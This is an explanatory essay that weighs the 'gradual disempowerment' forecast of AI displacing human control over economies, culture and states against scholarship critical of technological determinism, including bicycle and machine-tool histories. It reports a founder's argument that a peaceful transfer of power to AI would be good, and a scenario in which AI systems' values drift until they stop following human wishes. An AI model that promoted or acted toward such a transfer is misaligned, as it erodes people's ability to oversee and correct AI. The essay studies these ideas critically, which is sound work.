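# Gradual disempowerment and the critique of technological determinism

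## What is gradual disempowerment, and what is technological determinism?

Gradual disempowerment is the slow, possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. The term comes from AI safety, the field that studies how AI might cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, or that it determines the shape of society, or both. It is an older idea, and most scholars who write about it argue against it.

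Gradual disempowerment raises the question of technological determinism because proponents of the disempowerment argument expect competition to push firms and governments into replacing humans with AI, even if few people like where that leads. Since the 1980s, sociologists and historians of technology have collected cases in which a technical change that looked unstoppable owed a great deal to politics, particular firms and the technology's users. Whether those cases count against the forecast depends on exactly what the forecast claims and which of several views the word "determinism" refers to.

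### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden event, such as someone using AI to build a weapon or an AI system with its own goals seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe without such an event, in which no AI system has to scheme or even disobey. Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague and five co-authors released the paper in January 2025. A shorter version, *Position* (2025), appeared in July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

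Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that the large systems that run collective life, chiefly economies, cultures and states, are at present fairly well aligned with human interests. In AI research, "alignment" usually means that an AI system pursues the goals people intended for it. Kulveit and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the degree to which any system, including a labour market or a chatbot, satisfies what humans want. They do not claim that markets or governments are just, and they hold that nothing inherent in these systems guarantees their alignment.

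Two kinds of control keep institutions serving human interests. Explicit control consists of deliberate acts, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or buying products that match one's values. Implicit control is harder to see. Institutions need human labour and thought to function, so they have to provide, at least roughly, for the people who supply them. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas bring it to customers, mostly out of self-interest, and the customers can pay because they also have jobs. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of national output, and labour's share of that output has stayed near 60% for over a century, so most economic activity depends on people as both workers and consumers. Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may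 refuse an order. This gives governments a reason to educate people and some reason to avoid angering them. Ideologies need people to spread them, so even destructive ones have had to leave enough believers alive to do so.

Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control does more than voting or shopping to keep society aligned with human interests, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever lived without it.

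*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if institutions come to rely less on human labour and thought, implicit human control over them weakens. Explicit control weakens too, since a strike costs an employer little when AI can do the work, and a boycott by people without wages costs even less. Where a system already rewards outcomes that hurt people, AI may secure those rewards more efficiently than human staff did. Drift away from human interests in one system then spreads to the others, because companies that profit from AI can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If all the systems drift far enough together, humans will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves. The paper classes this as an existential catastrophe.

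Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to correct the economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income, only moves the problem from one system to the other. Citizens who live on state payments no longer fund the state, so the state gains leverage over them and loses a reason to respond to them. The paper cites rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income instead of taxes and can act more independently of their citizens. These states are decent evidence for the direction of the effect and weaker evidence for its size. Oil governments still employ human police and clerks, so there are historical cases of weak implicit control but none of its absence.

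*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, possibly better off than now, through ownership of capital, redistribution or a universal basic income, but their share of economic influence shrinks and most economic activity comes to serve AI operations. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who in some ways produce more elaborate art and circulate it more widely than ever, yet remain marginal within the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI-run enterprises might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need.

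It would be hard to tell from wages which of these outcomes was coming. The paper plots a simplified model in which wages grow early in automation and then collapse before machines can do every task.

### Why institutions would hand over control

The argument so far describes what would happen if institutions came to rely less on people. The case that they will rests on incentives, and Kulveit and colleagues list four for the economy.

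*Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, describes four incentives to replace people with AI. The first is competitive pressure. As AI gets better at choosing investments, managing supply chains and allocating resources, firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that give it up. The second is scale. A human expert takes years to train and can't be copied, whereas a company can replicate an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it without rest, which draws investors towards businesses that can grow in this way. The third is a gap in governance. Human labour brings minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI, in the paper's view, carried few equivalent costs at the time. The fourth is anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and individuals who expect machines to take over a task stop paying to develop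 human skill at it, which helps make the expectation come true.

The four incentives to replace people with AI are not equally strong. Only competitive pressure threatens those who don't adopt it. Scale and the governance gap make AI cheaper, which gives firms a reason to adopt it, but a parliament could narrow the gap by taxing AI work as it taxes wages. Anticipatory disinvestment depends on what people believe about the future.

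The paper describes the same mixture of competitive pressure and attraction in states and culture. Governments may fall behind militarily or economically if rivals give more power to AI. They are also attracted by cheaper administration and by AI officials that never form power bases of their own. In culture, the influence is mostly attraction. For example, people take up AI companions because patience and affection are scarce. But people who avoid AI are also at a disadvantage once enough social life runs through it.

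*Gradual Disempowerment* gets from these incentives to a forecast through one claim in its executive summary: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." If that were false, and some banks, towns and countries could keep people in charge and survive, a little poorer but intact, human influence would persist in those places and others could copy them. Disempowerment might still be widespread, but it would be patchy and reversible, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that it could be global and permanent. The claim also means the paper doesn't have to show that most people would choose to hand over control, because competition would displace those who refused, whatever the majority wanted.

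The sentence is true only if AI-run rivals do better at whatever the competition rewards, the competition is harsh enough to eliminate those who do worse, and nobody changes its rules. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect AI to perform well, and their account of shifted burdens is a reason to doubt that rule changes would last. They give less support for the claim that competition is harsh enough. In the body of the paper they write that firms with strict human oversight would "likely" suffer a significant disadvantage, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive", which is much weaker than "will eventually be displaced". Many firms survive for decades with higher costs than their best rival.

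### Three claims under one name

A forecast that competition leaves no room for refusal sounds deterministic, though Kulveit rejects determinism. The label is hard to apply or reject because it covers at least three separate claims: that inventions arrive in a fixed order, that societies must adopt whatever becomes available, and that a technology, once adopted, determines a society's social arrangements. Someone can hold any one of these claims and deny the others.

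The economist Robert Heilbroner gave the classic modern statement of technological determinism in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He asked how much truth there was in Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist.

Heilbroner believed that technology develops in a fixed sequence. He argued that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because it is the next stage on "one and only one grand avenue of advance". He offered three pieces of evidence: different people often make the same discovery at about the same time; technology advances without great leaps, so nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700; and informed people can predict in general terms what technology will be able to do decades ahead. He thought the sequence was constrained by the stock of knowledge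 and the level of practical skill. Hero of Alexandria built a toy steam engine in antiquity, but an engine that produced power economically had to wait until people could cast large iron cylinders accurately and other industries could supply the parts. Even then, James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble fitting piston to cylinder.

Heilbroner admitted that this fell short of proof. His examples show that some inventions need others first, but not that technology can advance along only one path, because a set of prerequisites usually allows many different routes. The evidence from simultaneous discovery is also weaker than it looks. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) report in *Introductory essay*, the opening chapter of a collection on the social shaping of technology, that inventions that seem to be the same often turn out to be importantly different.

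Heilbroner was more careful about how technology shapes society. He argued that a technology needs a certain kind of workforce and supervision. The hand-mill went with craftsmen who set their own hours, and the steam-mill with operatives who came to the factory when the machinery started. But he noticed that the Soviet Union had much the same machines as the capitalist countries and a different political order, and that Japan had women office workers and great newspapers with little help from typewriters or typesetting machines. Borrowing a term from the philosopher William James, he settled for "soft determinism", the view that technology strongly influences how production is organised but leaves much else open. He thought the computer might lead to either capitalism or communism, but would certainly bring technicians and bureaucrats.

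MacKenzie and Wajcman reach a similar conclusion with an older example. The historian Lynn White traced feudalism to the stirrup, which let a mounted warrior strike hard without falling off, and so made it worthwhile to reorganise society around an expensive class of knights. The stirrup may have had this effect among the Franks, but Anglo-Saxon England also had stirrups and had no feudalism of that sort before the Norman Conquest.

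Heilbroner's essay bears most directly on AI in its account of how societies adopt technology. He did not think that societies in general must adopt what they could build. Manufacture with interchangeable parts began in France, and independently in England, but did not take root in either country. It succeeded in America, which had government support, high labour costs and no guild traditions. Slave labour also tended to discourage machinery. But he made an exception for Western societies since about 1700, where he argued that markets have governed both the making of improvements and their spread, so that technical change seems like an impersonal force imposed from outside. The doctrine of laissez-faire strengthened this impression by holding back political control that might have softened the effects of technical change. He therefore called determinism "peculiarly a problem of a certain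 historic epoch", in which societies had set technical change loose before they had built the means to guide it. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber later distinguished three meanings of technological determinism. In the norm-based account, technology seems to run by itself because people have put efficiency and productivity above their political and ethical standards. In the unintended-consequences account, technology only has effects that nobody foresaw or controls. In the nomological account (from the Greek for "law"), which is the strictest, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology determine what comes next, whatever anyone wants.

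Sally Wyatt, a scholar of technology, looked at what people use determinism for and listed four types in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008). Managers use justificatory determinism when they cite new technology as the reason for redundancies that somebody decided on. Descriptive determinism is the belief that technology develops apart from society and then changes it. Methodological determinism is the research habit of starting from the technologies available to a society and working outwards. Normative determinism is the judgement that technology has grown so large and complex that it has escaped social control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual AI scenarios, uses the word in a sense close to the methodological one, for scenario-writing that gives priority to technical momentum.

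*The handbook of science and technology studies* (Hackett, Amsterdamska and colleagues, 2008) describes science and technology studies (STS) as the interdisciplinary field that examines how science and technology arise, develop and affect the world in their cultural, historical and social contexts. STS researchers came to treat determinism as an error because, in their case studies, they kept finding social choices inside technical ones. On this view, technology and society constitute each other (Wajcman, 2002, *Addressing technological change*).

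MacKenzie and Wajcman argue that technological determinism is partly right as a theory of society, since technology does affect how people live together. But they think its theory of technology, that machines change of their own accord and then affect society from outside, is mistaken. They also think this belief is harmful, because it leads people to ask only how to adapt to new technology and not how to shape it, which takes that choice out of politics.

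### Which claim the disempowerment argument needs

Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires the arrival of AI that can replace human thought in most of its roles, but it depends little on a fixed sequence of inventions. Even if social choices had decided every step of AI's development, from the data to the products, the rest of the argument would still hold. They also assume that AI differs from earlier machines. They argue that looms and calculators took over narrow tasks and left people to move into others, whereas AI may also take over the reasoning about when and how to do the task. This is an assumption about what a technology can do, so it can be tested with ordinary evidence.

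The claim about outcomes in "Gradual Disempowerment" requires only a mild determinism, close to Heilbroner's soft determinism. The paper says that institutions which no longer depend on people "might" drift from what people want. It attributes this drift to the loss of dependence, which oil revenue can also cause. In Bimber's terms, the argument combines the norm-based account, because institutions put performance first, with the unintended consequences account, because nobody planned the outcome. It does not need the nomological account.

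Kulveit and colleagues need the claim about adoption to hold at nearly full strength, at least in societies where firms and states compete. Their version is Heilbroner's, with geopolitical rivalry added to the market. MacKenzie and Wajcman's main objection, which is to treating technology as a force outside society, does not fit this account well, because the force in it is competition, which is itself social. Showing that engineers could have built a machine differently is therefore not enough to answer Kulveit and colleagues. A historian would also need evidence that the people who chose the other design stayed in business, or that people had arranged the competition and could arrange it otherwise.

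## Does anyone claim that AI must displace human control?

Some people do claim that AI must replace human workers whatever anyone decides, and at least one of them would welcome a peaceful transfer of power to AI. The fullest statement of the claim is *The future of AI is already written* (2025) by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded a company that helps to build such AI. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already fixed the course of civilisation, so humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers only delay the water. They conclude that AI agents that do entire jobs without a person will arrive, and that people can choose only whether to hasten them or wait for someone else to build them.

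This goes further than Heilbroner, who thought technical change had this force only in market societies. The essay also differs from the disempowerment forecast because it is about labour. Barnett and colleagues predict that machines will do virtually every job, but they do not discuss who will direct them.

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil published the essay in October 2025 on the website of their company, Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces in which an AI model attempts a task, such as debugging an application, and receives a grade that serves as a training signal. Its customers are the leading AI labs, according to *Mechanize Inc*, a profile on the recruitment site Built In. Mechanize says its long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work in the economy, and the essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. The founders gain if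 investors and recruits believe that automation is coming. That is a reason to check their argument carefully, but doesn't make it wrong. Their critics have interests too. Luke Drago, who wrote the longest rebuttal, *Technocalvinism* (2025), co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve a single user.

### The technologies people gave up

One objection is that societies have turned technologies down. The United States nearly gave up on nuclear power, and no country has developed human cloning. Barnett and colleagues raise both cases, but argue that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams generate electricity for about the same price. They add that cloning, even fully developed, would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. Only about one human generation has passed since it became feasible, and restraint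 so far therefore proves little.

They think the proper test is a technology with no substitute, and they choose nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite international efforts to stop them. They also cite other controls that failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but could not hold back Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door for the government, but the policy collapsed within five years. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology's development will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", although governments may manage to delay or regulate it.

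Drago objects that the essay starts with a claim about technology in general and ends with a narrower one about only those technologies that confer a decisive advantage. He also calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable, because if a society forgoes a technology, a defender can always reply that the technology's advantage can't have been decisive.

The charge is partly fair. The two exemptions rest on facts that anyone could have checked beforehand. Power stations burned coal long before the first reactor, and a cloned child would take as long to grow up as any other. But Barnett and colleagues never specify how large an advantage has to be or how quickly it must arrive, so a defender of the essay can classify each new case after seeing how it turned out.

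Nuclear weapons show how much room this leaves. Only nine states have them, though many more could build them. Governments have cut the world's stockpile since its Cold War peak, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. A defender of the essay could answer that countries under American protection have a substitute for their own bomb, or that the claim is only that somebody will develop the weapon. Both answers are reasonable, but the second allows a world in which a few governments hold a technology and most others survive without it. That is not the world Kulveit and colleagues describe when they write that those who resist will be displaced.

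A fair test would first rate the expected advantage of many technologies from documents written at the time, and only then count how many of them people gave up. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, although many contemporaries thought them inevitable. He had gathered about 160 candidate cases that could be used in such a test, though many still needed analysis. The hard part is working out which of them involved deliberate restraint. Early electric cars, for example, would not count if they lost to petrol cars because their batteries were weak.

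The historical record is also biased in the essay's favour. Nobody can demonstrate the advantage of a technology that was never built, so any list of overwhelmingly useful technologies will consist mostly of ones that were. Barnett and colleagues made the same charge of unfalsifiability against people who warn that AI will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), published the following month, they complain that these critics offer no standard argument to answer.

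Drago's stronger point is that people can sometimes create a substitute for a technology by choosing to fund one, whereas Barnett and colleagues treat the lack of a substitute as a fact about the technology. Solar and wind power could not compete with fossil fuels for a long time, but governments and investors who worried about the climate kept funding them, costs fell as production grew, and they became competitive.

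Whether AI could follow this pattern depends on whether a person working with AI can keep up with AI working alone. Barnett and colleagues think a person can't, and give the example of cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm helps a cleaner, but the cleaner still has to be there. A humanoid robot that does the whole job removes that limit, and a manufacturer can make a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once. They expect the same of nearly every job. They conclude that systems that fully replace people "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable", but if the systems are only likely to be more competitive, it follows only that their creation is likely.

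Drago replies that products that help people do their jobs have more potential customers than products that replace workers, so their makers can learn and improve faster. He also expects demand to grow as automation spreads, because people will pay to stay employable. He admits that he can't guarantee this will work, and notes that the market for such tools depends on ordinary people having money. If enough of them lose their jobs first, the tools may never become cheap. His argument is therefore that people can steer AI now, and it offers little reason to think they could still do so after a period of rapid automation.

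### Could people choose otherwise?

Kulveit and colleagues agree with Mechanize's founders that incentives favour replacing people, but they do not think the outcome is settled. They write that it is "currently possible to intervene" and suggest that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict the assets AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. They also suggest that researchers could track what share of large corporate decisions AI systems make, and develop AI delegates that represent people's interests and keep pace with institutions as they speed up.

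Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps unless states coordinate. Restrictions sacrifice economic value, and the more value they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to evade them. If only some countries adopt them, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have lost the most influence. Kulveit and colleagues also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their forecast is pessimistic, but it depends on what people do.

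In an online reply to the Mechanize essay, Kulveit objected that it denies agency altogether, including the possibility that people could get better at acting together on a large scale. He conceded that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but he thought the trend was towards more deliberate collective choice, and he argued that an "intentional civilization" could decide which technologies to pursue. In practice he expected a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who work to make human labour worthless.

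Another commenter called this trend wishful thinking and wrote that, even if it were real, such a change would take 100 or 500 years, while the problem of AI will arrive within 10 to 50. This is a serious objection to relying on the trend, since Kulveit's reply offers little evidence for it. But the objection does not support the essay's claim, because a society that learns to coordinate too late could in principle have done so in time. Kulveit's argument also does not require a wholly intentional civilisation. Agreements among a few states and companies might be enough to change what competition rewards, and governments have made such agreements about nuclear weapons without much wider unity.

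*Water Above the Ocean* gives a different reply. Its writer accepts the determinist label and argues that the way a society produces things largely shapes its institutions. Rice needs shared irrigation while wheat suits family farms, and ploughing rewards physical strength more than hoeing does, which affects the position of women. Like Kulveit and colleagues, the writer therefore fears what happens when governments no longer need their citizens' work. But the writer thinks that how a change happens matters even when the outcome is inevitable. The United States, Canada, Australia and India would all have become independent of Britain eventually. Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while independence in India came with a partition that killed hundreds of thousands of people and displaced millions.

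Barnett and colleagues can hardly deny that timing matters, because they argue for speeding up automation to bring medical cures and abundance sooner. Drago thinks they contradict themselves by recruiting for a cause they believe will win anyway, as Marx did when he called for a revolution he thought history guaranteed. This is not a contradiction, because someone can believe that an event is certain and still want it sooner. But if people can choose the date, they can also choose what depends on it, such as how much time legislators have to prepare. *Water Above the Ocean* makes the moral point that people who hasten a change are not "innocent agents of gravity".

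The founders are also less certain about the results of automation than about its arrival. In early 2025, Barnett put the chance of human wages falling below subsistence level at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. But Fortune reported that Besiroglu told the news site TechCrunch that wages would rise, because people would be more valuable in roles that AI cannot perform. It is hard to see which roles those would be if machines can do virtually every job.

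In the exchange with Barnett, Kulveit pointed to a 2023 comment in which Barnett described people automating their work, retiring and leaving AI systems in charge, after which the systems' values drift and they stop following human wishes. Barnett called this very bad and was unsure how to prevent it, though he thought AI might help people foresee and soften it. In 2025 he replied that the scenario was still his best guess at how things could go wrong, but that he should have distinguished violent disempowerment, in which AI systems take power by force, from peaceful or voluntary disempowerment, in which people transfer power to them through legal and economic processes. People might, for instance, grant AI systems rights and hire them to run institutions. Barnett considers violent disempowerment wrong, but he thinks the peaceful kind would probably be morally good, or at least neutral, and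 hopes his work will bring it about.

He does not want people to end up destitute. He expects automation to create so much wealth that charity, state welfare, dividends and a few jobs in which customers prefer a human will support almost everyone. Kulveit and colleagues would class that outcome as relative disempowerment, and they worry that people without economic influence could not ensure that the support continued.

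Barnett distinguishes force from consent, but gradual disempowerment fits neither category well. Nobody seizes control, and each transfer is legal. Yet the essay he co-wrote predicts that companies which don't recognise where automation is heading will struggle or be forced to adapt, and that countries which refuse AI will quickly fall far behind. If so, many of those who hand over control will do it because refusing would ruin them. Full automation is inevitable only if people can't refuse it, and in that case their consent is only a formality.

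### What simultaneous invention proves

Barnett and colleagues make a separate argument about the order in which inventions appear. They call this order the "tech tree", after the diagrams in strategy games that show which discoveries unlock others. Their evidence is that inventors have repeatedly arrived at the same invention independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it, the method smelters still use. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran a jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of an almost identical design the same day. Barnett and colleagues also quote the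 sociologist Robert Merton, who thought independent multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

These cases are good evidence that no single inventor was indispensable. Without Hall, Héroult would still have invented the aluminium process that same year. By the same reasoning, if one AI company declines to build a system, another will probably build it before long.

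Simultaneous inventions are weaker evidence that the order of invention is independent of society, because the two inventors in each pair lived in similar societies. Hall and Héroult could draw on the same published chemistry, and both lived in industrial countries with a use for cheap light metal. Whittle and von Ohain both worked in states that were rearming. People with the same knowledge and the same customers will often find the same solution, whether those conditions arose by necessity or by accident.

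Societies that had no contact with each other make a better test, so Barnett and colleagues turn to the Aztecs. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years, yet it had irrigated agriculture, cities on a grid plan, currency, monumental stone buildings, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

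Maas argues in *No True Scotland* that comparisons of this sort can depend on how civilisation is defined. If a society counts as a civilisation because it had monuments, armies and bureaucracies, then the finding that civilisations converge on these features is circular. Societies outside the usual list achieved a good deal without the usual features. Cahokia, in North America, became a complex and dominant hierarchical society without a writing system. Maas thinks historians of technology should admit such cases as evidence even though they are premodern, while accepting that recent societies may teach us more. He also doubts that the industrial revolution is a clean dividing line, since scholars still disagree about whether coal, population, printing or a culture of improvement made it possible.

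His cases are evidence against the claim that humanity as a whole follows one path. They are much weaker evidence against Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument concerns societies that now compete intensely with one another. Drago's example of the state has the same limit. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states, which he attributes to the absence of the kind of competition that produced them elsewhere. Competition is therefore the deciding factor in his explanation, as it is in the disempowerment argument.

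His example of the wheel is more useful, because it separates invention from adoption. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long, but had no carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas and used them to carry goods. Whatever the reason, Mesoamericans invented the wheel independently, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, but did not use it widely.

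The Spanish eventually brought wheeled transport to Mexico. Drago replies that the spread of a technology differs from its invention, which defends his point about invention but concedes something about adoption. The disempowerment argument requires only that those who do without a technology eventually give way to those who use it. However, carts had little to do with the Spanish victory, and Mesoamerican societies had done without them for many centuries before it.

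With AI, the corresponding gap is between a model that could run a company's purchasing department and a company that lets it do so without a manager. Several laboratories may well produce such a model within months of each other. Whether companies then dismiss the manager depends on how much they would save, who is liable for mistakes, what their rivals do and what the law allows, none of which can be inferred from two lawyers filing papers about the telephone on the same day.

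## What did the case studies of bicycles and machine tools show?

Scholars who reject technological determinism rely mostly on detailed histories of particular machines. They start before anyone knew which design would win and follow the people who argued about it. The most influential of these histories is about the bicycle. David Noble's history of automatic machine tools bears more directly on AI, because it concerns two ways of automating the same skilled work, one of which left workers far more control.

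### The social construction of technology

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker proposed a general method for writing such histories, called the social construction of technology, or SCOT. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) took the method's main principle from the sociology of science, where researchers had begun to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. A sociologist who follows this principle can't explain the belief in X-rays by their existence and use social causes only to explain why some physicists once believed in N-rays, a form of radiation that turned out not to exist.

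Pinch and Bijker applied the same principle to machines. Historians often assumed that people adopted a machine because it worked well. Pinch and Bijker argued that historians need to explain the success itself, and that failed machines need the same kind of explanation.

One of Pinch and Bijker's examples is Bakelite, an early plastic. Histories of plastics tend to begin with its excellent properties, as if these had guaranteed its future. But for about ten years after the process was published in 1909, hardly anyone recognised Bakelite as a marvellous material, and its prospects worsened during the First World War. In 1918 a wartime surplus of phenol, its main ingredient, made Bakelite cheap enough to compete with materials such as celluloid. Pinch and Bijker leave open whether it would have become prominent otherwise. The example shows that good properties were not enough, though they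 still mattered, since cheap phenol would not have rescued a useless plastic.

A researcher who uses SCOT first looks for the relevant social groups, which are sets of people who share an understanding of what an artefact is and what problem it solves. A group can be an organisation, such as an army, or a scattered set of people, such as customers. It can also consist of people who hate the artefact, such as the Victorian villagers who threw stones at cyclists and pushed sticks into their wheels.

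An artefact can develop in several directions because each group sees different problems in it and each problem has several possible solutions. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretive flexibility. The groups disagree about what counts as a working version of the artefact, as well as how they feel about it, and designers who listen to different groups build different things.

The argument ends in closure, when the groups regard their problems as solved and one design becomes standard, even if an engineer might disagree that the problems are solved. In *Of Bicycles, Bakelites, and Bulbs* (1995), Bijker added that people then build up shared goals, skills, theories and ways of testing around the settled design. He called this a technological frame, and it makes it hard to reopen the debate over the design.

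### How the bicycle got its shape

In the 1870s the usual bicycle was the high-wheeled Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so at a given pedalling rate a rider could go faster only with a bigger wheel. The Rudge Ordinary of 1892 had a 56-inch wheel and carried its rider nearly 15 feet with each turn of the pedals.

The men who rode the Ordinary, a high-wheeled bicycle, were mostly young, athletic and fairly well off, and they rode for sport. The rider sat almost directly above the centre of the front wheel, so he could fly over the handlebars if it hit a stone. Women and older men therefore considered the machine dangerous. Women also had to ride in skirts, and many people thought they shouldn't ride at all. In 1885 a magazine told a young woman that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other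 way of getting to church. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a later summary of the method, describes the Ordinary as two artefacts, a "Macho machine" and an "Unsafe machine".

Different views of the bicycle led to different designs. Makers who cared about speed enlarged the front wheel, while those who cared about safety lowered it, moved the saddle back or changed the angle of the fork. These safety changes produced machines such as the Xtraordinary of 1878. Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 had a fairly low front wheel and a chain that drove the rear wheel.

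The Bicyclette failed commercially, while manufacturers sold some of the modified high-wheelers, although in hindsight the Bicyclette looks like the ancestor of the modern bicycle and the modified high-wheelers look like dead ends. Pinch and Bijker therefore treat the invention of the safety bicycle as a process that lasted from 1879 to 1898, rather than as an event in 1884. It took until the end of that period for "safety bicycle" to mean, without further explanation, a low-wheeled machine with a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air-filled tyres.

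Pinch and Bijker identify two ways such disputes close. One is persuasion, which they call rhetorical closure. For example, the makers of the Facile, a bicycle with a 40- or 42-inch front wheel, advertised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were hazardous. The other is redefining the problem, and their example is the air tyre.

Dunlop and other promoters of the air tyre offered it as a cure for vibration, which was a nuisance on bicycles with small wheels. Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not have that problem. Many engineers expected the tyre to slip sideways on muddy roads and be hard to keep inflated, and the public thought it looked ridiculous. When a racing bicycle with air tyres first appeared on the track, spectators laughed, but they stopped when it outpaced its rivals. Soon race organisers had to give high-wheelers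 a considerable start, and before long every serious racer used air tyres. Sporting cyclists and the public had accepted the tyre as a way to go faster, without being persuaded that vibration mattered. Pinch and Bijker do not explain how the engineers came to accept it.

They add that nothing made speed on a track the natural test of a bicycle, since a track is as unlike an ordinary road as a racing car is unlike a family saloon. That is true, but the air tyre was faster, and not because of how any group interpreted it. Once people had agreed that racing counted, a racer who refused the new tyre lost. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar, on a larger scale, to happen to firms that refuse AI. Cyclists who did not race were under no such pressure and could choose another way to reduce vibration, and manufacturers were still selling frames with springs in 1896.

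Nick Clayton, a historian of cycling, disputed the accuracy of the bicycle history in an exchange with Pinch and Bijker in the journal *Technology and Culture*, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on its details. Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (1993) argued more generally that Pinch and Bijker planned to connect an artefact's design to the wider society, but left this to a separate, later stage of research and described the relevant groups too thinly to carry it out. Klein and Kleinman's *The Social Construction of Technology* (2002) likewise describes SCOT as centred on the actions of groups. Others object that it overlooks people who never had a say in the design.

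### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts. In the 1940s a skilled machinist read the drawing of a part, decided how to cut it and guided the tool. Because metalworking shops made many parts in small batches, they could not justify building a special machine for each part, as a car factory could. To automate this work, engineers needed a machine that could follow changeable instructions, and they found two ways to produce them.

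In 1946 and 1947, engineers at General Electric in Schenectady, New York, developed record-playback. A machinist made one part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. Numerical control, which the US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed from 1949, began with a mathematical description of the part, which a programmer translated into commands for the cutting tool. Both methods could produce identical parts without a machinist guiding each one, but record-playback needed a machinist to create the program, while an office worker could write one for numerical control.

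In *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble set out to show that numerical control won out for reasons other than being better or cheaper. In an earlier essay, *Social Choice in Machine Design*, he reported that the military spent $62 million on developing it in the decade to 1959. Even so, it performed poorly, did not pay for itself and cost too much for small private firms. The engineers had expected programming to be easy because they didn't realise how much of machinists' knowledge had never been written down.

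Noble explained the choice partly by relations between firms. The Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts and could pay for them, so it and its large contractors shaped the technology, while the thousands of small workshops that might have wanted something simpler had no comparable influence. Relations between managers and workers also mattered in his account. Industrial conflict was fierce in the United States after the war, and numerical control offered managers a way to move decisions about speed and method from the shop floor to the office. One of Noble's interviewees said of General Electric's system that numerical control let management set the pace of cutting and the output, which record-playback had left to the machinist.

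The evidence for the Air Force's role is stronger than the evidence for managers' motives. Budgets and contracts document the Air Force's role, and nobody seriously disputes that it paid for the early work. But Noble had to infer from interviews, trade literature and the way managers used the machines that they preferred numerical control because it gave them power over workers. Managers who said they wanted control might also have believed it would lower costs, in which case the two motives can't be separated.

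British experience suggests that firms without a customer like the US Air Force saw little reason to pay for numerical control in the 1950s. Hamilton (1997), a thesis on British industry, describes four projects that British firms began in the mid-1950s to develop automatic controllers for machine tools. Automation dominated public debate at the time, but the expected market did not appear, and the firms abandoned all four projects. This does not show that potential buyers would have chosen record-playback instead.

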